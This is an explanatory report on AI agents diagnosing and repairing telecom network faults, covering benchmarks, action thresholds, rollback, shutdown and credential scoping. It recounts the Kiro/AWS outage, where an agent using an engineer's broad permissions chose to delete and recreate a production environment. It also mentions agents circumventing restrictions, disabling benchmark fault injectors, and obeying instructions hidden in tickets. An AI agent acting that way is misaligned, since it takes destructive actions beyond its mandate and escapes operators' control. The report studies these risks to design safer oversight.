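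GPT-5.5 solved 47.6% of these tasks, Claude Sonnet 5.5 34.9%, Qwen3.7-Max 25.4% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 17.5%. Human experts solved far more, 81%, taking 40 to 60 minutes per task. Their failures on the rest suggest that the tasks are hard even for specialists with plenty of time.

No model solved more than 11% of the tasks about ports and links, although GPT-5 succeeded with link failures in NIKA. The scores are probably low because these tasks average about two faults each, and an agent that finds only one gets no credit. In a real network, such an agent would repair one fault and leave the customer disconnected.

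Access to evidence mattered as much as the choice of model. GPT-5.5 solved 37% of the 19 tasks in which the most direct diagnostic command was unavailable, and 74% when the researchers made direct evidence available. Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 74% either way. Operators may therefore be able to improve some agents' diagnoses by giving them more read tools, which is much less risky than giving them execute tools.

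GPT-5.5 skipped at least one check that the experts considered necessary in 47 of its 60 correct diagnoses. Yan and colleagues counted a check only if the agent ran the exact command on the exact device, so this count may be too high. Still, an agent that guesses well from partial evidence is hard to trust on the next fault, and it leaves less evidence for an engineer reviewing its work.

TeleLogs tests how well models diagnose radio faults. Each question describes a road test in which a phone's 5G download speed fell below 600 megabits per second. The model receives the measurements and the antenna settings and picks the cause from a list that includes an antenna tilted too far down and a phone that switches cells too often. All the evidence is in the question, so the model does not choose what to investigate.

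In January 2026 the *Open Telco Leaderboard Dataset* listed TeleLogs scores of 75% for GPT-5.2, 57% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 53% for Gemini 3 Flash. Each score came from 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little. Small, specially trained models have since matched or passed these scores. *TelecomGPT-R1* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 75% for a 9-billion-parameter model. The method with the four checks reached 94.2% with a model of only 1.5 billion parameters.

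Wang, Wu and colleagues show how a larger model, GPT-5.5, misdiagnosed a fault. It based its diagnosis on the phone switching cells just as its speed dropped, and never checked the antenna's tilt, which was the actual cause. Models trained for the test learn to make such checks every time.

These high scores probably do not carry over to other faults. Many answers in TeleLogs follow fixed rules, such as checking whether a vehicle's speed is above 40 kilometres per hour, and a model trained on those rules has learned much of the test. The method that scored 94.2% reached only 64.7% on TelecomTS, a set of recordings from a laboratory 5G network. The method's developers have not yet tested it on transport faults, core faults or real operators' incidents.

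TeleLogs is one of seven tests in GSMA's Open Telco benchmarks. Powell and Tiller give two reasons for such work in *Scaling Telco AI from Ambition to Reality*: general models struggle with telecom's language and data, and only 16% of the industry's AI deployments target the network itself. AT&T's OTel 2.0, released in July 2026, scored 91.74% on the leaderboard, according to GSMA Intelligence's *AT&T charts a new course with OTel 2.0*. Wang, Wu and colleagues report averages of 82.1% for their own model, 75.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 73.3% for Claude Opus 4.6.

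These averages are a poor measure of diagnosis, because most of the seven tests cover standards, mathematics and other telecom knowledge. Early in its training, TelecomGPT-R1 averaged 75.2% but scored only 42% on TeleLogs. Answering written questions about faults is also much easier than investigating them. In *Free-Text Evaluation of LLMs for 5G Domain Knowledge and Fault Analysis* (2026), the small model GPT-5.4-Mini answered 98.3% of 5G fault questions correctly.

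*TelcoAgent-Bench* (Bariah, Mefgouda and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents follow the right procedure. An engineer describes a radio problem in English or Arabic, and the agent has to call the right tools in the right order and ignore irrelevant ones. The test has 49 scenario templates, with 30 variations of each. The published scores cover eight small models, with at most about 8 billion parameters each. The best, Granite-3.3-8B, followed the reference procedure exactly in 30% of cases, and no other model did so in more than 16%. Yet the models' final summaries in English scored between 0.82 and 0.89 for similarity to the correct ones, where 1 means the same meaning.

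Such similarity scores are a poor measure of diagnosis. In one example from *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a test on cloud incidents, file uploads failed because a setting had changed in a load balancer, which distributes traffic between servers. The model's diagnosis was a generic problem with a backend service or database, but it scored well because it repeated the symptom and used the usual phrases of an incident report. An operator comparing products should ask whether "accuracy" measures whether the cause is right or only whether the wording is similar.

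### What emulated networks and known answers leave out

Emulated networks run real routing software, but on ordinary computers. NIKA's developers acknowledge that emulation cannot reproduce faults that appear only at very high speeds or need special hardware. CTBench uses recorded output from real equipment, so the agent sees a network that does not change. In a live network, traffic shifts, alarms clear by themselves and an engineer may be changing the same router.

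Every test question also needs a known answer, which tends to exclude the most confusing incidents. Yan and colleagues kept 126 of 205 candidate root-cause tasks. They dropped any task on which its author and a reviewing expert could not agree, for instance about whether it was solvable or whether the answer was complete. This makes the scoring fair, but real operations centres still have to deal with faults that experts disagree about. The tickets in *FaulT-Bench* are similarly tidy, because researchers wrote them.

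None of these tests follows a fault across radio, transport and core, where agents are supposed to have their greatest advantage over older tools. In some ways the tests could make agents look worse than they are, because an operator's agent may have records of past incidents to consult, as BiAn does, and models keep improving. But the scores don't estimate how an agent would perform in a particular operator's network.

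### When a diagnosis is good enough to act on

An agent with a diagnosis can act on it or pass the case to an engineer. Suppose a correct repair gains an amount B compared with waiting for the engineer, for example in minutes of outage avoided. A wrong repair costs H, measured in the same units. If the agent is right with probability p, acting gains on average:

pB − (1 − p)H

Escalating gains zero, because it is the baseline. Acting is therefore better only when pB is greater than (1 − p)H, which rearranges to:

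p > H / (B + H)

With B = 1 and H = 9, the threshold is 9/10, or 90%. An agent that acts at 80% confidence gains 0.8 and loses 1.8 on average, a net loss of 1. At 95% confidence it gains 0.95 and loses 0.45, a net gain of 0.5.

The threshold depends on the repair. Restarting a base station that already serves nobody can do little harm, so H might be 0.25 and the threshold 20%. Restarting a router that still carries traffic for sixty working sites might have an H of 99, which requires 99% confidence. The threshold also depends on whether engineers are available. If nobody is available at night and B rises from 1 to 3, the threshold for a repair with an H of 9 falls from 90% to 75%.

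Below the threshold, the agent doesn't have to escalate at once. It should keep investigating while a useful read query remains and the outage is not getting worse, because another query uses few resources and may identify the cause.

The formula's inputs are hard to get right. H has to include rare, very large outages, which are the hardest to estimate. And p has to be the probability that the repair is right, which is lower than the probability that the diagnosis is right if the agent can identify the fault correctly but choose a bad repair.

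An agent's average test score should not be used as p, because some faults are much easier to diagnose than others. GPT-5 named the cause in 55% of NIKA's incidents. If it acted on every diagnosis, its repairs would have a net benefit only if the harm from a wrong repair was less than about 1.2 times the benefit of a correct one. But an agent that is right 55% of the time overall may be right 95% of the time on one kind of fault, and it could safely act on those cases if it could tell which they were.

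### Whether agents know when they are right

The threshold works only if the agent's confidence is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the diagnoses it gives 90% confidence are correct. Suppose an agent states 95% confidence in each of 100 diagnoses, and B and H are again 1 and 9. If 95 are right, acting on all of them gains 95 and loses 45, a net gain of 50. If only 70 are right, acting on all of them gains 70 and loses 270, a net loss of 200, even though every diagnosis cleared the 90% threshold.

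NIKA, *FaulT-Bench* and CTBench score the agents' answers but not their stated confidence, so the available measurements of confidence come from related fields. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) examined models that sort IT support tickets into categories. All the models were overconfident, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 33 to 59 percentage points. In one set-up, GPT-4o-mini gave every ticket 100% confidence and was right 46% of the time.

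Operators can correct overconfidence by comparing a model's past confidence with its results. In the same experiments, this reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy to between 1 and 5 points. But for GPT-4o-mini, it replaced 100% with 48% on every ticket. That score is about right on average, but a useful score must also be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. If the model needed 90% confidence to act, it would never act.

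Measuring agreement among several models gave a somewhat better signal. With eight language models, a correct answer had more agreement than a wrong one 59% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is too weak to support a 90% threshold by itself.

A prototype of *ARGUS* (2026), an agent that investigates failures in cloud software, estimated its own confidence, but the estimates were poorly calibrated and changed between runs of the same incident. The developers replaced them with a fixed rule based on how many of the agent's tool calls succeeded and how many other sources, such as past incidents, contributed to the investigation. The rule is consistent and easy to audit, but it measures how much evidence the agent gathered, not whether the agent interpreted it correctly.

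A separate program trained to predict whether a model's answer is right looks more promising. *Pinocchio* (2026) found that such a program identified errors much better than the models' stated confidence did. For some answers, the model's stated confidence was 100% but the program gave less than a 1% chance of being right, and all of these answers were wrong. In a simulated helpdesk, the program let 35% to 43% of answers through without human review, and 88% to 90% of these were correct.

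That is slightly short of what a repair with a 90% threshold requires, and it comes from helpdesk questions rather than network faults. Before relying on such a score, an operator would have to check it against its own past incidents, separately for each kind of fault, because an agent that is well calibrated on broken links may still be overconfident about congestion.

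## How does an agent plan, carry out and undo a repair?

An agent turns a diagnosis into a plan that specifies the exact change, when to make it, how to check that it worked and how to undo it. Network equipment can reverse a bad configuration change automatically, even after losing contact with the agent, but this cannot restore dropped calls or undo what other systems did in the meantime. In public tests, the best agent repaired 79% of faults in cloud software, but the best language model fully repaired only about a quarter of faulty network configurations.

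### From diagnosis to plan

The agent first chooses between a workaround, which restores service quickly, and a lasting repair, which removes the cause. A workaround may not need a full diagnosis. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) notes that a cloud operator can move work off a faulty machine, restart a faulty program or reverse recent changes without knowing what went wrong. If a router card fails, sending traffic over a backup path first makes sense because a new card may take hours to arrive. But someone must later replace the card and remove the workaround.

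In the forty-site example, a router's list lacks one VLAN label. Extending the coverage of neighbouring cells would be a workaround, but it would save little time because the lasting repair takes a single edit.

The agent then has to write the exact change. Suppose the forty sites use label 110, the sixty working sites use 120, and the base stations' management traffic uses 130. "Restore label 110" is too vague, because on some equipment the usual command for this list replaces the whole list. An agent that entered only 110 would reconnect the forty sites, disconnect the other sixty and lose contact with all one hundred base stations. A complete plan might look like this:

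| Part of the plan | Entry for the forty sites |
|---|---|
| Change | Add label 110 to the list. The new list should read 110, 120, 130. |
| Preconditions | Label 110 is still missing. Nobody has changed the router since the agent read its settings. The transport team confirms that the removal was a mistake. |
| Steps | Save the settings, lock them, draft the change, validate it, apply it on a ten-minute timer, check service, make it permanent. |
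| Success | Within eight minutes, all forty alarms clear and traffic at those sites is normal for the hour. The other sixty sites are unaffected. |
| Stop | Any of the sixty sites loses service, or the router reports an error. |
| Rollback | Cancel the change or let the timer expire. After that, remove only label 110. |

The agent should ask whether the technician intended the removal, perhaps to isolate a security problem. It should compare traffic with the same hour on other nights because even a healthy site carries little traffic at 02:30. The rollback would put the forty sites back out of service, as they were before the repair. It limits the damage from a bad repair but leaves the original fault unfixed.

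The order of steps matters more when a repair involves several devices. For instance, an agent moving traffic to another path should open the new path before it closes the old one. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents in network and IT operations, describes deploying a correct configuration without a temporary disruption as the real challenge, harder than finding the configuration.

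### How a router can reverse a change by itself

Many routers accept changes through NETCONF, a standard protocol for reading and changing device settings. Enns, Bjorklund and colleagues, in *Network Configuration Protocol (NETCONF)*, define the current version. A router that supports the relevant options keeps a candidate configuration, which is a draft, separate from the running configuration, which controls live traffic. The forty-site repair would go as follows:

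1. The agent locks the configurations so that no other NETCONF session can change them.
2. It adds label 110 to the candidate. Live traffic does not change.
3. It asks the router to validate the candidate. The router looks for errors such as a reference to something that does not exist.
4. It sends a confirmed commit with a ten-minute timer. The router applies the candidate to live traffic and starts the timer.
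5. The agent checks the alarms and traffic at all one hundred sites.
6. If the repair has worked, the agent sends a second commit, which makes the change permanent. Otherwise it cancels the change or lets the timer run out, and the router returns to its earlier settings.

A confirmed commit is a change that still needs to be confirmed. Under the rule quoted in the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2013), the device must revert the change if no confirmation arrives in time. If a change cuts the agent's own connection to the router, the agent cannot send an undo command, but the router will still revert the change.

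Validation gives much weaker protection. The technician's faulty list would have passed, because a list without label 110 is still valid. Only the service check in step 5 can show whether the forty sites are back in service, so an agent that confirms the change as soon as the router accepts the command loses this protection.

The timer has to suit the repair. If base stations take up to four minutes to reconnect, a two-minute timer would reverse a good repair before anyone could see that it had worked. A one-hour timer would allow for slow recovery, but if a bad change cut off the agent, the damage could last an hour.

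If the agent's session ends before it confirms a change, an ordinary confirmed commit reverts. A persistent one stays in place until the timer expires or someone cancels it, as an engineer explained on the NETCONF mailing list. This is useful if the agent's connection is unreliable, because a brief disconnection does not reverse a working repair. If the router restarts before confirmation, it must return to its earlier settings.

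Netconf Central (2011) lists validation, confirmed commit and rollback-on-error as separate, optional device features. Rollback-on-error undoes the whole edit if one part fails, but only on that device. An agent should check which features a router supports before relying on them, especially on older equipment that accepts only typed commands.

### What a rollback cannot restore

According to *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), an agent can restore an earlier state exactly only if someone recorded that state in full, the agent has the authority to write it back, and no outside party has seen or acted on the change. A router's saved settings can meet the first two conditions, but the third usually fails within seconds on a live network because phones and other routers react to the change.

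A restart, the simplest example, ends calls and data sessions that pass through the equipment, and restoring the old settings does not bring them back. Some equipment restarts whenever its configuration changes, according to another message on the NETCONF mailing list. On such a device, a change and its rollback could cause two outages. A confirmed commit may not work, because the restart would trigger the return to the earlier settings.

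A successful repair can also cause an overload when phones reconnect. Suppose a repair restores 2,000 sites at once and a million phones try to register with a core that can handle 5,000 requests a second. If the requests arrived at that rate, every phone would be registered in 200 seconds. But if each phone retries every 20 seconds, 50,000 requests arrive each second, ten times what the core can handle. The core may then spend much of its time on requests that have already timed out. Reversing the repair would disconnect the phones that had registered and lead to another surge when service returned.

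In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) reproduced the same mechanism in a hotel-booking application. They set requests to time out after 50 milliseconds and retry up to 30 times, sent 3,000 requests a second, and briefly overloaded the processors. The retries kept the system overloaded after the disturbance had ended. An agent can reduce this risk by restoring sites in groups. In the forty-site example, one edit reconnects every site, but the base stations still accept commands, so the agent could first block phones from the forty cells and then reopen ten at a time. This would probably be excessive for forty sites, because it adds eighty commands that could go wrong.

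By the time an agent reverses a change, a ticketing system may have closed the ticket and a crew may be on the road. The agent can only compensate for these effects, for instance by reopening the ticket and recalling the crew. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes classifying every action in advance as fully, partly or not compensable, and requiring explicit permission for the last kind. Its rules would also authorise the compensating action together with the original one, so an agent allowed to dispatch a crew would also be allowed to recall it.

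A rollback can erase changes that somebody else made after the agent saved the settings. Suppose the agent saves a router's settings at 02:20 and an engineer adds an unrelated route at 02:40. Restoring the saved file at 03:00 would delete the engineer's route. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests with text files, restoring a complete earlier copy erased the other person's later work every time. A method that compared the versions and removed only the agent's edit kept that work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and left the decision to a person when they overlapped. For this reason, once the timer has ended, the plan for the forty sites removes only label 110.

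It is also hard to judge which actions are reversible. Waghmare and Sufi drafted reversibility ratings for 536 software tools, and one of them reviewed 150 with AI assistance. Of the 148 he rated, his rating matched the draft for 75 and was more cautious for 67. An operator should therefore test the undo for each kind of repair on its own equipment before relying on a reversibility rating.

### Partial failures, repeated commands and old data

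A repair with several steps can fail partway through. If an agent blocks forty cells while repairing a router and loses its connection after unblocking ten, the other thirty stay blocked even though the router now works. To recover, the agent or an engineer needs a record of every step. *SAFEFLOW* (2025), a protocol for AI agents, logs each action with an identifier, a time and whether it is complete. It also records which steps depend on others, so that a failure leads to a local rollback or a new plan for the affected steps.

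If an entry is incomplete, the router may still have applied the command but lost the connection before it could reply. The agent should read the router's settings before it tries again.

Repeating a command is safe only if the second attempt has no further effect, a property called idempotence. Adding label 110 to a list that already contains it changes nothing. Restarting a router twice causes two outages. Sending "lower the antenna by two degrees" twice lowers the antenna by four degrees, which the agent can avoid by giving the target angle instead. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends making every retried step idempotent and giving each command an identifier so that the receiving system can detect duplicates.

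Old information causes similar mistakes. If a traffic counter updates every fifteen minutes, an agent that reads it five minutes after the repair may see figures from the outage and reverse a change that worked. The agent needs the time of each measurement as well as its value. It also needs to check the repair's preconditions again just before making the change, because an engineer may have fixed the router while the agent was planning.

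### Why a sudden stop can cause an outage

An engineer may want to stop an agent because it seems to have the wrong diagnosis, or to free the router for a more urgent incident. But ending the agent's program can leave the network in an unsafe state. If the agent has applied label 110 with an ordinary confirmed commit, ending its session makes the router remove the label, and the forty sites fail again. Any cells the agent has blocked also stay blocked after its program ends.

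*Revisable by Design* distinguishes an agent's context from the state of the outside world. Software can always restore an earlier context by deleting the later text, but it can restore the outside world only to the extent that the agent's actions can be reversed. If an agent restarts with a shortened context, that context may no longer include a record that the agent changed a router.

An orderly shutdown could follow these steps:

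1. The agent starts no new changes and cancels any that are waiting.
2. It finds out whether its last command took effect.
3. It finishes the current step, reverses it or leaves it in place, as the plan specifies for that point in the repair.
4. It releases its locks and checks that no timer will later reverse a change that should stay.
5. It gives an engineer the log, the current state of each device and the remaining work.
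6. The operator withdraws its permission to make changes.

If the operator withdraws the agent's permissions before it has cleaned up, the agent can't undo its changes. But if an attacker controls the agent, or the agent keeps issuing harmful commands, the operator has to cut it off immediately, even though this may leave a repair partly done. Engineers or a separate program must therefore be able to run the rollback without the agent. Short repairs make this easier because there is less to reverse.

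### Undoing a failed attempt before trying again

STRATUS, Chen and colleagues' cloud-repair system, shows how much a reliable undo can help. It uses separate agents to detect faults, diagnose them, repair them and undo failed repairs. Only one agent at a time may change the cloud system. STRATUS either rejects irreversible actions or replaces them with reversible ones, such as moving a file to backup storage instead of deleting it.

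Before each repair attempt, STRATUS records the system's state and gives it a severity score based on alerts, broken service targets and unhealthy machines. The repair agent then runs up to 20 commands. If the score is no worse afterwards, STRATUS keeps the result. Otherwise, the undo agent undoes the commands, starting with the last, and the repair agent tries another plan. In one example, a faulty software version raises the score from 15 to 30, and the undo brings it back to 15.

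Chen and colleagues measured the benefit of undoing failed repairs using the 13 repair problems in AIOpsLab, a test that injects faults into running cloud applications. With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, STRATUS solved two problems when it had one attempt at each, three when it could retry without undoing its earlier changes, and nine when it undid each failed attempt before retrying. The sample is small, but the difference is large, plausibly because each failed repair left in place adds a new problem to the original one.

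The rule for keeping a repair can miss new damage because it relies on a single score. Suppose each site without service adds one point. A repair that reconnects all 40 sites but disconnects ten others lowers the score from 40 to 10, so STRATUS would keep it. An operator can prevent this with a separate rule that no working site may lose service. The undo also comes too late for some customers, who would have had worse service while the score was 30.

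### How well agents repair faults in tests

Most public tests of repair use cloud software, which companies also hope to repair with agents. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes how Google is developing such agents for its own operations. The cloud tests call a repair a mitigation, which means service has recovered, whether or not the agent understood the cause. The table gives the best published results from four tests.

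| Test | System | Repair problems | Best repair rate | Model used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIOpsLab | Cloud applications | 13 | 69.2% | GPT-4o |
| ITBench | Cloud applications | 18 | 50.0% | GPT-4o |
| SREGym | Cloud applications, servers and hardware faults | 90 | 78.5% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Cornetto | Router configurations | 231 | 25.5% | GPT-5.2 |

The 2025 AIOpsLab and ITBench results come from STRATUS. The ITBench figure probably overstates STRATUS's ability, because it solved eight problems by restarting the failing programs, which happened to remove the artificial fault. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that restarting may not fix a real fault such as a wrong setting. Clark and colleagues add that in both tests an agent can find the program that injects the fault and switch it off.

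Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, now runs a newer version of ITBench that covers only diagnosis. In *ITBench-AA* (2026), a model examines saved data from 59 incidents and names the components responsible. It scores zero on an attempt if it misses any of them and loses points for blaming others. The best score rose from 47% in May 2026 to 56.2%, achieved by GPT-5.6 Sol, in the latest results on the *ITBench-AA Benchmark* page. Diagnosis has improved quickly, but these scores don't measure whether repair has improved too.

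SREGym is the most demanding of the cloud tests. Each agent investigates a running system, submits a diagnosis and then repairs the fault. A language model grades the diagnosis, while programs check whether users' requests succeed and the system is healthy. Clark and colleagues ran every problem three times, both with and without brief, unrelated disturbances. The results without disturbances were:

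| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% |
| STRATUS, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% |

Agents repaired the fault more often after a correct diagnosis (68% to 89% of the time) than after a wrong one (22% to 62%). When the diagnosis was wrong, some agents succeeded by recognising a familiar symptom and applying the usual remedy, and others by noticing that the fault had persisted and trying something else. About 30% of the successful repairs by STRATUS with Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed a wrong diagnosis. An operator who counts only restored service would miss these wrong diagnoses, and the fault may return if its cause remains.

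The disturbances reduced the share of correct diagnoses for every agent, by about ten percentage points for the three strongest. The agents tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the fault. They also did much worse on 13 problems of kinds missing from the older tests. Without disturbances, the three strongest agents both diagnosed and repaired only 15% to 28% of these. When a disk returned occasional errors, STRATUS and Claude Code blamed the application and never proposed checking the disk. In the overload problems, no agent identified both interacting causes.

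Cornetto, the benchmark from *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues, 2026), is the closest equivalent for networks. It uses generated configurations for networks of 20 to 754 devices, with one to eight faults inserted in each. A model receives the network map, the configurations and a list of broken requirements, such as "router A can reach network B", and writes its changes. A simulator then calculates how the repaired network would forward traffic, whereas *FaulT-Bench* grades a written fix and NIKA has no way to evaluate repairs. A repair succeeds only if it restores every broken requirement and breaks no others.

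GPT-5.2 had the highest success rate, 25.5%, although it averaged about 77 out of 100 for diagnosis. Models often stopped after finding only some of the faults. They also did worse on larger networks, as agents did in diagnosis tests.

Cornetto also measures harmful side effects. GPT-5.2 had a regression score of 8.6%, meaning it broke roughly nine more requirements for every hundred that the original faults had broken. Claude 4.5 Opus scored only 3.5% and fully repaired almost as many networks (24.3%), but it restored fewer requirements on average. An operator might reasonably prefer Claude, because an engineer can finish an incomplete repair more easily than trace a new fault.

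### What carries over to telecom networks

The cloud results apply best to core functions that run as software on ordinary servers, like those in Telstra's trial. These systems often have spare copies, and their management software records their intended state and can restore it. A base station or transport router may have no spare, and its users notice a restart. In SREGym, restarts made up 29% to 40% of the changes made by Claude Code and Codex, and relying on restarts this much in a radio network would disrupt service.

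Retrying is also more disruptive on a live network. STRATUS allowed up to nine retries and took almost 14 minutes per AIOpsLab problem on average. Nine failed attempts on a transport router could disconnect the same customers nine times, even if the undo worked perfectly. For such equipment, the success rate of the first attempt matters more than the rate after retries, unless the agent can try its plans on a digital twin. Newer models would probably do better on the first attempt than GPT-4o did.

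Cornetto's configurations resemble those of a transport network, but its success rates could underestimate or overestimate how often an operator's agent would succeed. Each model had to submit its repair without seeing the simulated result, and an agent that could test and revise its repair would probably do better. But each model also received an exact list of what was broken, which an operations centre rarely has. The simulator compares only the final states of the network, so it cannot show calls that drop during the change or phones that overload the core afterwards.

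Bilal and colleagues find much less complete evidence for agents that change configurations than for agents that only read and diagnose. Operators can fill part of this gap by testing recovery themselves. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends injecting faults to measure recovery instead of assuming from a design diagram that it will work. On a laboratory router, engineers could end the agent's session just after its first commit, withhold the reply to a command, or change a setting the agent is working on. They would then check that every device is in a known state and that an engineer can use the log to take over.

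## Which credentials should the agent hold, and for how long?

A remediation agent should have its own identity and get permission to change the network for only one task and a few minutes at a time. It proves that permission with a credential, a key, token, certificate or password that another system accepts. The router, or an access system in front of it, has to enforce the limits, because agents have repeatedly found ways around restrictions in their instructions and tools. Automatic expiry protects against forgotten and stolen credentials, but an agent can do serious damage within seconds of receiving a valid one.

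### Borrowing an engineer's session

The easiest way to connect an agent is to run it inside a session that an engineer has already opened. Nobody has to create a new account, the agent can't do more than the engineer could, and one person is clearly responsible for it.

An engineer's rights are usually much wider than any one repair needs. If a transport engineer is allowed to edit 400 routers, an agent in her session can edit all 400, even when it only needs to fix one. The routers also record every command under her name, so an investigator can't easily separate her work from the agent's.

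| | Engineer's session | Own identity with delegated rights |
|---|---|---|
| Rights | Everything the engineer may do | Only what the task needs |
| End of access | When the session closes | At a fixed time, or when the ticket closes |
| Name in the logs | The engineer | The agent, and the person it acts for |
| Approval by a second person | The agent's change may pass as the engineer's own | The operator can require a person to approve the agent's changes |
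| Stopping the agent | The engineer may lose access too | The operator withdraws the agent's rights alone |

### The Kiro outage at AWS

An outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, shows what can go wrong when an agent works with an engineer's access rights. The Financial Times first reported it in February 2026. According to The Decoder's summary, four people familiar with the matter said a customer-facing system was interrupted for 13 hours in December 2025. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, change the system, and Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". According to The Stack, a senior Amazon employee told the newspaper that there had been two such outages, both "small but entirely foreseeable".

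Amazon disputes this account. In a public reply, it blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It says the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer contacted Amazon about the interruption. It calls the claim of a second outage "entirely false".

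In Capacity's *AWS outage linked to its own AI tools* (2026), Amazon says the region is one of its two in mainland China. Last Week in AWS, a newsletter critical of Amazon's reply, says the outage affected Cost Explorer in the company's mainland China partition, a separate section of its cloud.

The two sides disagree more about blame than about what happened. Amazon, quoted by The Stack, says the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. Cord Cutters News' *Amazon Reportedly Blames Humans for AI-Made Code That Broke Amazon’s AWS* adds that Kiro inherited those permissions, so the usual approval by several people did not apply. That detail comes from a small outlet retelling the Financial Times story, but it fits Amazon's later decision to require peer review for production access.

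A person with the same role could have deleted the same system, as Amazon says, but probably wouldn't have done so to fix a fault. Excess permissions can go unused for years because no engineer would think of using them that way, and then become dangerous when an agent inherits them.

Amazon also points out that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting unless users configure it otherwise. This default is useful, but it is a setting in the agent's own software. A narrower role would have blocked the deletion no matter how the engineers had configured Kiro.

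Amazon's account of AI's role in its outages warrants some caution. Fortune (2026) reports that internal documents about a series of incidents originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, and that the reference disappeared before a meeting about the incidents. This does not establish what caused the December outage.

### What NGMN and governments ask for

NGMN asks that every agent have a provable identity and a tightly scoped role instead of a borrowed session. The agent must follow the principle of least privilege, holding only the permissions its current task needs. The operator should grant access just before the agent needs it, with a built-in timer that ends it, and leave no permissions in place when the work is finished. The agent must also break its goal down into specific technical actions and prove that it has the right to carry them out.

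The agent should keep the same identity for its whole working life, even though its keys and permissions change constantly, so that the operator can link its record of past repairs to the right agent.

NGMN's project leads, Johann Reindl and Guenter Klas, say in Fierce Network's *NGMN* that a proof of concept can start without these measures, particularly if it involves only one agent, but that the measures are essential once several agents work on a live network. Otherwise, operators risk having unapproved agents whose actions nobody can trace. Starting without the measures makes sense for an agent that only reads, but is harder to defend for one that can change equipment, since the published accounts of the Kiro outage involve a single agent with a single role.

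Reindl and Klas could not say how widely operators already use agent identities. NGMN finds that existing frameworks do not define how to manage those identities across domains, so an operator with agents from several suppliers may have to work out its own method.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for AI agents in February 2026. It proposes a demonstration project based on existing standards, and it contains more questions than rules. The questions cover how organisations should identify agents, limit their rights and record whom they act for.

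*Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners in other countries, recommends verified identities, short-lived credentials and human approval for high-impact actions. It also advises organisations to start with low-risk tasks, which would rule out most repairs to transport routers as a first project.

The UK's Telecommunications Security Code of Practice, first issued in 2022, predates these agents but deals specifically with telecom networks. Under the code, privileged access, which includes the right to change network equipment, should be temporary and tied to a ticket with a specific purpose, and administrators should not share accounts. Letting an agent work in an engineer's session would be hard to reconcile with the rule against sharing accounts.

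### How an agent proves who it is and whom it acts for

Operators can implement most of these rules with existing technology. For example, the platform that runs an agent can issue it a workload identity, which the agent uses to prove which program it is. The agent's files then don't need to contain a password.

SPIFFE is an open standard for such identities. In a typical set-up, a small service on the agent's machine checks facts about the program, such as which user account runs it and which software image it came from. If these match an entry the operator has registered, the service issues a certificate with the agent's name. The certificate may last only an hour, and the service renews it automatically while the program runs.

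The certificate proves that the right program is running, but it doesn't show whether the program's decisions are sound. If an attacker hides an instruction in a ticket and the model follows it, the agent's certificate is still valid.

An identity also gives the agent no rights by itself. To get them, it can use OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, an internet standard from 2020. The agent sends an authorisation server two tokens, one representing the engineer it acts for and one representing itself. The server checks both and returns a new token that names the engineer and the agent. This is called delegation. The standard also allows impersonation, in which the new token names only the engineer, but that would bring back the main problem with a borrowed session.

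The server should limit the new token to actions that the engineer and the agent are both permitted to take and that fall within the ticket's scope. Suppose the engineer may change any setting on 400 routers, while the agent may change only lists of permitted VLAN labels, but on 3,000 routers. If the ticket concerns one router that both may change, the token should cover only the VLAN list on that router. The standard doesn't specify how to calculate this limit, so the operator has to write the policy.

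When agents pass work to each other, the token can record the whole chain. If a cross-domain agent asks a transport agent to carry out the repair, the token would name both. The standard requires the system that receives the token to base its decision on the token's main contents and the current agent. Earlier agents are listed for information only. Any limits on the cross-domain agent therefore do not carry over automatically, so the server has to narrow the transport agent's own token.

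Many faults start at night, when no engineer has requested a repair. The agent could then act on behalf of a manager who has approved that kind of repair in advance, so a named person would still be responsible for letting it act.

### How a router enforces the limits

Many routers cannot interpret these tokens, so the operator also needs controls that work on the equipment itself. Operators have long used a protocol called TACACS+ to control typed commands. The router sends each command and the user's name to a central server, and runs the command only if the server permits it.

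This works well for simple commands, but its rules usually match only the text of a command. A command that loads a file or runs a script might make many changes that the server never checks individually. The operator should block such commands for the agent's account, or the agent could use one to make a change the server would have refused.

For agents that use NETCONF, a companion standard defines access rules that the router enforces. Each rule covers a group of users, a part of the configuration and the operations they may perform, such as reading, creating or deleting an entry. The router applies the first rule that matches. If no rule matches, the router by default allows most reading and blocks writing. When an agent commits a draft configuration, the router checks the agent's rights to each setting that would change.

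The way a router stores a setting limits how narrow a rule can be. In the forty-site example, the agent has to put label 110 back on the router's VLAN list. If the router stores each label as a separate entry, a rule can let the agent add 110 and change nothing else. If the router stores the list as one piece of text, the rule has to let the agent rewrite the whole list, including the label that sixty working sites need. In that case, another system has to check the new text before it reaches the router.

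A credential broker can do this. It is a program between the agent and the network that holds the secrets and uses them on the agent's behalf. The repair would go as follows:

1. The model asks the broker to add label 110 to the router's list, and gives the ticket number.
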